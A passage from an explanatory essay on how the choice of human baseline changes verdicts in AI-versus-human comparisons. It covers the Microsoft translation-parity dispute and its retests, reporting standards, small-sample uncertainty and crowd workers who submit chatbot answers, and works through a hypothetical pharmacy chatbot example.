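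*TasteVal* had an average of three experts per task. Each model attempted each task six times, and its main score was the average. *TasteVal* therefore compares a model's typical attempt with the best of about three expert attempts, which makes Opus 5.5's lead more impressive.

For other models, the choice of baseline could change the conclusion. Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.72 and GPT-6 Astra had one of 1.60, but both 95 percent intervals include 1, so neither model was clearly ahead of the experts' best attempts. Both might have been clearly ahead of the average expert. The average is usually more relevant to a laboratory deciding whether to give a problem to a model or to one of its researchers, because the laboratory can't know in advance which researcher will have the best idea.

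## What the cases share and how to design a comparison

In some of the disputes so far, using a different human baseline reversed the verdict on the AI system. In others, it changed only the size of the gap between the system and people. In the rest, nobody tested the people whose scores might have changed the verdict.

| Comparison | People | Tools, time and motive | Items | Verdict on AI | Effect of the change |
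|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, 2025 | The public; superforecasters | An hour for 20 questions; nine days with shared forecasts | Questions from markets and databases | Better than the public, worse than superforecasters | Reversed |
| GPT-4 on GPQA | Skilled non-specialists; specialists | Non-specialists had web search and over 30 minutes per question | Hard science questions | Slightly better than non-specialists, far worse than specialists | Reversed |
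| RE-Bench | Experts | Two hours; longer limits | AI research tasks | Ahead at two hours, behind with more time | Reversed |
| Questions about pictures | Online participants | An 80-millisecond glimpse; question first and no time limit | The same 960 questions | 13 of 20 models ahead; 6 of 20 ahead | Reversed for 7 models |
| Personal conflicts | Reddit users | Volunteers with no stake in the conflict | Only posters the forum blamed; a mix of posts | More lenient; harsher if the forum blamed fewer than about 36% | Reversed |
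| Difficult diagnoses | General physicians | No reference tools; textbooks and internet | Published teaching cases | 3.7 times as accurate; 2.3 times | Size changed |
| News summaries | BBC journalists; freelancers | Opening sentences for a website; about 15 minutes for $4 | News articles | Far more faithful; slightly more faithful | Size changed |
| Medical summaries | Specialists | Writing for other doctors | 100 clinical articles | More broad claims | Press officers not tested |
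| Fact-checking by SAFE | Crowd workers | Paid online work | About 16,000 facts | More accurate | Professional fact-checkers not tested |
| AI answers about the news | None | None | 30 questions | Significant problems in 45% of answers | No people tested |

Changing the people or their conditions can reverse a verdict only if the model's score lies between the two human scores. On GPQA, GPT-4 scored between the non-specialists and the specialists. On the journal cases, DxO scored far above doctors with or without reference tools, so the tools changed the ratio between the scores, but DxO's was still higher.

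As models improve at a task, they usually pass the weaker group of people before the stronger one. The choice of human baseline matters most while models are between the two groups. On GPQA, the best models have now passed both. Summaries fit this pattern less neatly, because some newer models made broad claims more often than older ones.

When the human baseline changes, it is often hard to tell which part of the change mattered. ChatGPT beat volunteer doctors on Reddit and lost to physicians who were advising colleagues on drug treatment, but the two groups also answered different questions. A dispute about machine translation provides a clearer test, because researchers kept the same AI system and separately changed the texts, the judges and the human translation.

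### Microsoft's claim of parity in translation

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as finding no statistically significant difference between scores for human and machine translations. This is a weaker standard than an equivalence test, which requires evidence that any difference is small.

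Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence at a time with an English translation. They used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning.

| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 |
| New human translation from an agency | 68.5 |
| Google Translate's output, corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Human translation supplied with the test set | 62.1 |
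| Google Translate | 54.1 |

Microsoft's system tied with the agency's translation and did significantly better than the one supplied with the test set. Hassan and colleagues had ordered the agency's translation because the supplied one contained errors. If they had compared their system only with the supplied translation, they could have announced that it was better than people.

### Retests with professionals and whole articles

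Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, compared the same system with the same agency translation, but their judges were professional translators with almost 14 years' experience on average. The judges chose the better version or called a tie, without knowing which was which. Some judged accuracy against the Chinese text, and others judged only the quality of the English. They judged single sentences in random order and whole articles, all originally written in Chinese.

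| What the professionals judged | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| English, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51% |
| English, whole articles | 22% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

When professional judges rated single sentences for accuracy, the machine's lead was not significant, so using professional judges was not enough to overturn Microsoft's result. When they rated whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation. They also preferred the human translator's English in both formats, but Microsoft had not tested the quality of the English.

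How much of a translation judges see affects which errors they can notice. In one article about an app, the human translator consistently called it "WeChat Move the Car", while the system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" within six sentences. A judge who sees only one of these sentences can't notice the inconsistency, but a newspaper reader would.

Läubli and colleagues state that they assumed from the start that professional translation was still better. Getting the result they expected doesn't make their test more accurate, but people do read whole articles, and the inconsistent names are real errors.

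### Original texts and expert judges

Another problem with Microsoft's test set was that half of its 2,001 Chinese sentences were translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, so it may be easier for a machine to translate.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues tested this with two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology. They ranked translations by the agency, Microsoft and Google, and could see the sentences before and after each one. The team converted the rankings into scores that work roughly like chess ratings.

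| Original language and judges | Human | Microsoft | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, all judges | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| Chinese, all judges | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Chinese, professionals | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Chinese, bilingual researchers | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |

The human translation was clearly better only for texts originally in Chinese, and the professionals saw a larger difference than the researchers did. The professionals also agreed with each other more often (0.25 against 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

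Toral and colleagues then reanalyzed the ratings that Microsoft had collected. For texts originally in Chinese, the crowd workers had rated the human translation about 5 points out of 100 higher than the machine translation. The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.06 in one analysis and below 0.05 in another). For texts originally in English, the human translation scored no higher. This is the cleanest evidence that the choice of texts mattered, because the judges and the rating method were Microsoft's.

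The two teams later combined their work and added a second human translation, from an agency that edited heavily for natural English. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) report in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* that professionals judging whole articles preferred this translation to the machine's for accuracy by 50 to 41 percent, which was not a significant difference. They preferred the original agency's translation to the machine's by 52 to 37 percent, which was significant. Whether a researcher finds a significant human advantage in accuracy can therefore depend on which agency supplied the baseline.

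A bilingual member of the team also marked errors in 150 sentences without knowing who had translated them. The first agency's translation had at least one error in 81 sentences, the second agency's in 103 and the machine's in 118. The machine's translation had errors in the most sentences, but both human translations also had errors in more than half.

Läubli and colleagues recommend professional judges, whole documents, texts in their original language, a separate rating for fluency, and human translations that haven't been edited so heavily that they lose accuracy. In 2019 the main annual machine translation contest began using only original texts and showing judges the surrounding document. An English-to-Czech system that had beaten the human translation in 2018 did significantly worse than the human translation that year. The contest uses new texts each year, so the new method may not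 explain the whole reversal.

These results show that a test can miss a difference when its judges see too little of the text or its items are unusually easy. All of the systems tested are obsolete, so the results don't show how current models compare with translators.

### What published baselines leave out

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built SAFE, looked for such weaknesses across AI research in *Position*. They drew on research about measurement and AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, running and reporting a human baseline, and applied it to 115 published baselines. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and models reliably.

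Their review identified the main faults that Romero and colleagues list: samples that are small or chosen for convenience, different test items for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites the same review when it advises testers to calculate in advance how many people they need. *STREAM* also warns that testers sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money, which makes the scores harder to compare.

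Kang and colleagues audited picture benchmarks and found that 28 of the 49 papers with a human baseline did not state how many people it was based on.

Such omissions make it hard to explain why two baselines differ. The V* benchmark asks about small details in large pictures. Its published human score is 98.95 percent, which its developers meant only to show that people could solve the task. On a sample of its questions, Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6 percent even with unlimited time. They saw the pictures at a fixed size, so some details may have been too small to make out. A model that scored 80 percent would be far below the published human score but far above the new one.

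*STREAM* sets out what a report should include when it covers tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It distinguishes the minimum requirements from what earns full credit.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How the testers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Results | A suitable summary of their scores | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and important differences from the model's test |
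| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the testers motivated people, and time spent on a typical question |
| No human baseline | A brief reason and another point of comparison | Details that support both |

The standard covers only reporting, so a badly designed baseline can earn full credit if its developer describes it fully, though readers could then see the problem. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports on leading models from spring 2025 against the standard. All three developers gave some of the recommended details, but included many inconsistently.

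*STREAM* also warns that a weak baseline can overstate risk. Suppose biologists score 40 percent on questions about dangerous pathogens when they have an hour and little reason to try, and 65 percent when they have a day and good pay. A model that scores 55 percent would appear to know more than experts if compared with the first score, but less if compared with the second. In a test of medical advice, a weak baseline would instead overstate the model's benefits.

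### A design that starts from the decision

Starting with the decision that the comparison is meant to inform avoids most of these problems. Suppose a pharmacy chain is considering a chatbot to answer customers' questions about medicines. Pharmacists answer these questions by phone during the day, and nobody answers them at night. Whether to use the chatbot during the day and whether to use it at night are separate decisions that need different baselines.

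For the daytime decision, the baseline should be the pharmacists who now take the calls. The chain should test a random sample of them, since volunteers may be unusually confident or interested in AI. For the night decision, it should test customers with whatever they would otherwise use before morning, such as a search engine or the leaflet in the box.

The chain then has to decide which conditions to match. Burnell and colleagues want people and models to have the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. That is a good rule for comparing abilities, but for a decision about replacement, the pharmacists should have their usual database and few minutes per call, even if the chatbot works differently.

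Deliberately varying one condition can also help show what causes the human errors. If the chain gives some pharmacists 15 minutes per question and their errors mostly disappear, the problem is a lack of time, and hiring more pharmacists might solve it. If the chain also changed the reference tools, it couldn't tell which change had helped.

The questions should be a random sample of those that customers have asked, including the dull ones. The chain may want to add questions about rare but dangerous drug combinations, because a random sample would contain too few to measure. It can do so if it reports them separately or weights them in the total by how often customers ask them. *Soohak* (2026), a test of research-level mathematics, compared people with models on 79 problems and deliberately included a high share of hard ones, because a small number of hard problems often can't separate strong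 solvers. *Soohak* states that the scores apply only to those 79 problems, not to the full set.

The judges should not know which answers came from the chatbot. The chain can put all the answers in the same format and check whether the blinding worked by asking the judges to guess the source of each one. It should choose experienced pharmacists as judges and show them whole conversations, for the same reasons that translation researchers use professionals and whole articles. Läubli and colleagues also slipped in translations with the words shuffled, and replaced a judge who failed to notice enough of them.

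Finally, the chain should say before the test which baseline will guide each decision, and afterward report every baseline it measured. The following invented results show what it might find.

| Who answered | Answers with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | 4% |
| Pharmacists, usual time | 5% |
| Pharmacists, 15 minutes | 2% |
| Customers using their usual sources | 15% |

If the test was large enough, these results support using the chatbot at night. For the daytime, the chain still has to choose between the chatbot and more staff, based on costs and what customers want. A headline that the chatbot "beats pharmacists" would leave out the most useful finding, that pharmacists with more time made half as many errors as the chatbot.

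The conditions behind a result easily get lost when someone else repeats it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) charts the diagnosis cases from the DxO preprint under the heading "AI crossed the expert baseline". According to the note under the chart, the doctors were generalists working without search. A reader who skips the note would probably assume they were specialists with their usual tools.

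Averages also hide differences between people. Romero and colleagues therefore want a model's score to show where the model falls in the range of human performance. The chain learns more from "more accurate than 60 percent of our pharmacists" than from "above average", provided it has tested enough pharmacists.

### Few people and many questions

A baseline can include thousands of answers and still be very uncertain. Suppose five pharmacists each answer 400 questions and get 70, 74, 80, 86 and 90 percent right. Their average is 80 percent, and a chatbot gets 85 percent.

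If the researcher treats all 2,000 answers as independent, the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000, or 0.9 points. That gives a 95 percent margin of about 1.8 points either way, and the chatbot looks clearly better. But this margin only shows how precisely the test measured these five pharmacists. The chain wants to know about all its pharmacists, and a different five might have included two more like the one who got 70.

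To allow for this, the researcher should treat each pharmacist's score as one observation. The five scores have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, so the standard error of their average is 8.2 / √5, or 3.7. For a sample of five, the margin of error is 2.78 times the standard error, or about 10 points. The average for all the chain's pharmacists could plausibly be from 70 to 90 percent, so the chatbot may be better or worse than that average.

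Testing more people would improve the comparison, but adding questions would barely change it. The next table assumes that pharmacists' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points and that the rest of the variation is chance.

| Test | Total answers | Margin if answers are independent | Margin that allows for differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, 400 questions each | 2,000 | ±1.8 | ±10.2 |
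| 5 people, 4,000 questions each | 20,000 | ±0.6 | ±10.0 |
| 20 people, 100 questions each | 2,000 | ±1.8 | ±4.2 |

Researchers often estimate this kind of uncertainty with a bootstrap. A computer draws a new group of five from the original five thousands of times, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time. *HugAgent* (2025), a test of how well models predict individual people's beliefs, resampled its 54 participants this way because running the models repeatedly does not capture uncertainty about the people. The gap between models and people was clear on one task, but the intervals overlapped on another, so the paper does not claim a difference there.

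The choice of questions adds uncertainty too, since another 400 might have been harder. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) accounts for both sources of uncertainty by resampling the participants and the test scenes in each of 10,000 draws. This method, called bootstrapping, understates the uncertainty when there are very few people. For the five pharmacists, it would give a margin of about 6.5 points instead of 10.

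The translation retests also have this weakness. Toral and colleagues collected 6,675 comparisons, but from only five judges, two of them professionals. In the experiment by Läubli and colleagues, four translators judged the accuracy of whole articles, and the statistical analysis treated their ratings as independent. The human translation's advantage there was significant at the 5 percent level, but might not have been if the analysis had allowed for differences between translators. Both teams acknowledge that they had few judges. The combined evidence against Microsoft's claim is stronger than any one of these results because several different changes to the test produced results that went against the claim.

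### The cost of a good baseline

A good baseline can be affordable. The professional translators in the first retest received an average of $188.75 each, or about $1,700 for all nine, and *Soohak* paid its participants $340 for sessions of about four and a half hours. Some baselines are much more expensive, such as the one in *TasteVal*, where each expert attempt cost about $9,000.

A small sample can also be enough when the gap is large. The five pharmacists in the example are too few to show whether a chatbot that scores 85 percent is better than the staff, but enough to show that one that scores 50 percent is worse. Researchers can save money by testing people on a random subset of the questions, if they compare the model on the same ones. They can also reuse an old baseline if they give its date and remember that people's tools have changed since.

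If a human baseline is still too expensive, the claim should be narrower. *STREAM* lets developers omit the human baseline if they explain why and offer another comparison, such as a score that a panel of experts has judged to be worrying. Developers of less capable models can compare them with a leading one. *STREAM* warns that if everyone compares new models only with other models, abilities can rise to a dangerous level without any single comparison looking alarming.

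### Experts who already use AI

Another objection is that experts who work without AI are becoming hard to find. METR (2026) had this problem in an experiment on how much AI speeds up programming. From August 2025, it paid 57 developers to work on their own projects and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Between 30 and 50 percent of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

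METR concluded that its estimates of the speedup were unreliable and probably too low, because the tasks and developers that gained most from AI were missing. Cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. The experiment compared people's work with and without AI, not people's work with a model's, but anyone recruiting unaided experts faces the same problem, because those who agree to take part may not be typical.

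The right baseline depends on the decision the comparison is meant to inform. An employer whose staff already use AI should compare the model with staff who use AI, because those are the people it would replace. Professional forecasters who consult language models are a fair baseline for this purpose. Testing whether a model has an ability that people have still requires a baseline of people working without AI. For that, METR sensibly suggests shorter and more intensive sessions, perhaps with higher pay, and tasks that the researchers choose.

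Researchers can also allow AI only for the part of the work they don't want to compare, as Jaffe and Sherburn did with coding.

### Crowd workers who submit AI answers

A baseline from an online platform may include answers that a chatbot wrote. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33 to 46 percent of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a language model when asked to summarize research abstracts. Before chatbots, Hassan and colleagues noticed that crowd workers hired to translate often used online machine translation.

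How much this matters depends on how common it is. Suppose people would score 70 percent on a task without help, the chatbot they use would score 90 percent, and the model under test scores 75 percent.

| Share of answers from a chatbot | Measured "human" score | Apparent result for the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 5 points ahead |
| 1% | 70.2% | 4.8 points ahead |
| 16% | 73.2% | 1.8 points ahead |
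| 33% | 76.6% | 1.6 points behind |

The best recent evidence puts the overall rate of AI-assisted submissions near the low end. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their 712,930 submissions on Prolific. They found that workers had used ChatGPT for 1 percent of submissions, although 68 percent of the workers had used it for at least one. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions.

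This result is reassuring for typical studies, but less so for tasks that a chatbot does easily and people find tedious, such as summarizing. The figure also leaves out other chatbots, which most of these workers used too. In a survey for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers reported seeing AI use in their data. The overall rate could still be low, since a researcher needs to notice only one such answer to say yes.

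Precautions against AI use can reduce it, but they can also lower the human score. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe an experiment with 720 Prolific workers. They asked some of them directly not to use AI and showed the text as an image to prevent copying. Estimated AI use fell from 28 to 16 percent. But workers who got the direct request also left more of the essential keywords out of their summaries, even when the summaries seemed to be their own. Blocking copy and paste also removes one of the best clues that someone has used a chatbot.

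Workers who use AI against the rules have little to lose financially. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions to studies that had explicitly banned AI and had already decided whether to pay. The researchers running those studies paid for all 60. Because a few workers cause most of the problem, Sehgal and colleagues suggest checking each worker's record across many studies as well as single answers. When an important claim rests on a small baseline, it is safer to test people in a supervised room.

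### When a human score is unnecessary

The last objection is that the comparison with people is sometimes irrelevant. If a chatbot tells a customer to take ten times the right dose, the pharmacy has to correct the answer no matter how often pharmacists make the same mistake. The absolute standard is enough to identify the error and decide that it needs fixing.

Some tests don't need a human baseline. *STREAM* accepts that a human score may be uninformative when the task is trivially easy for people, or when weaker models have already far outscored experts. In such cases the report should say that the testers assumed the human score and did not measure it. For example, the chart in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* gives people 100 percent on household tasks because the tasks are meant to be routine. That figure means that people can do the tasks, not that they never make mistakes.

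But the absolute standard isn't enough to decide whether the chatbot or a pharmacist should answer the pharmacy's next customer. If the chatbot gives a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers, that is too often, and the developer should try to prevent it. Whether the pharmacy should switch the chatbot off in the meantime depends partly on how often the pharmacist who would replace it makes an equally dangerous mistake.
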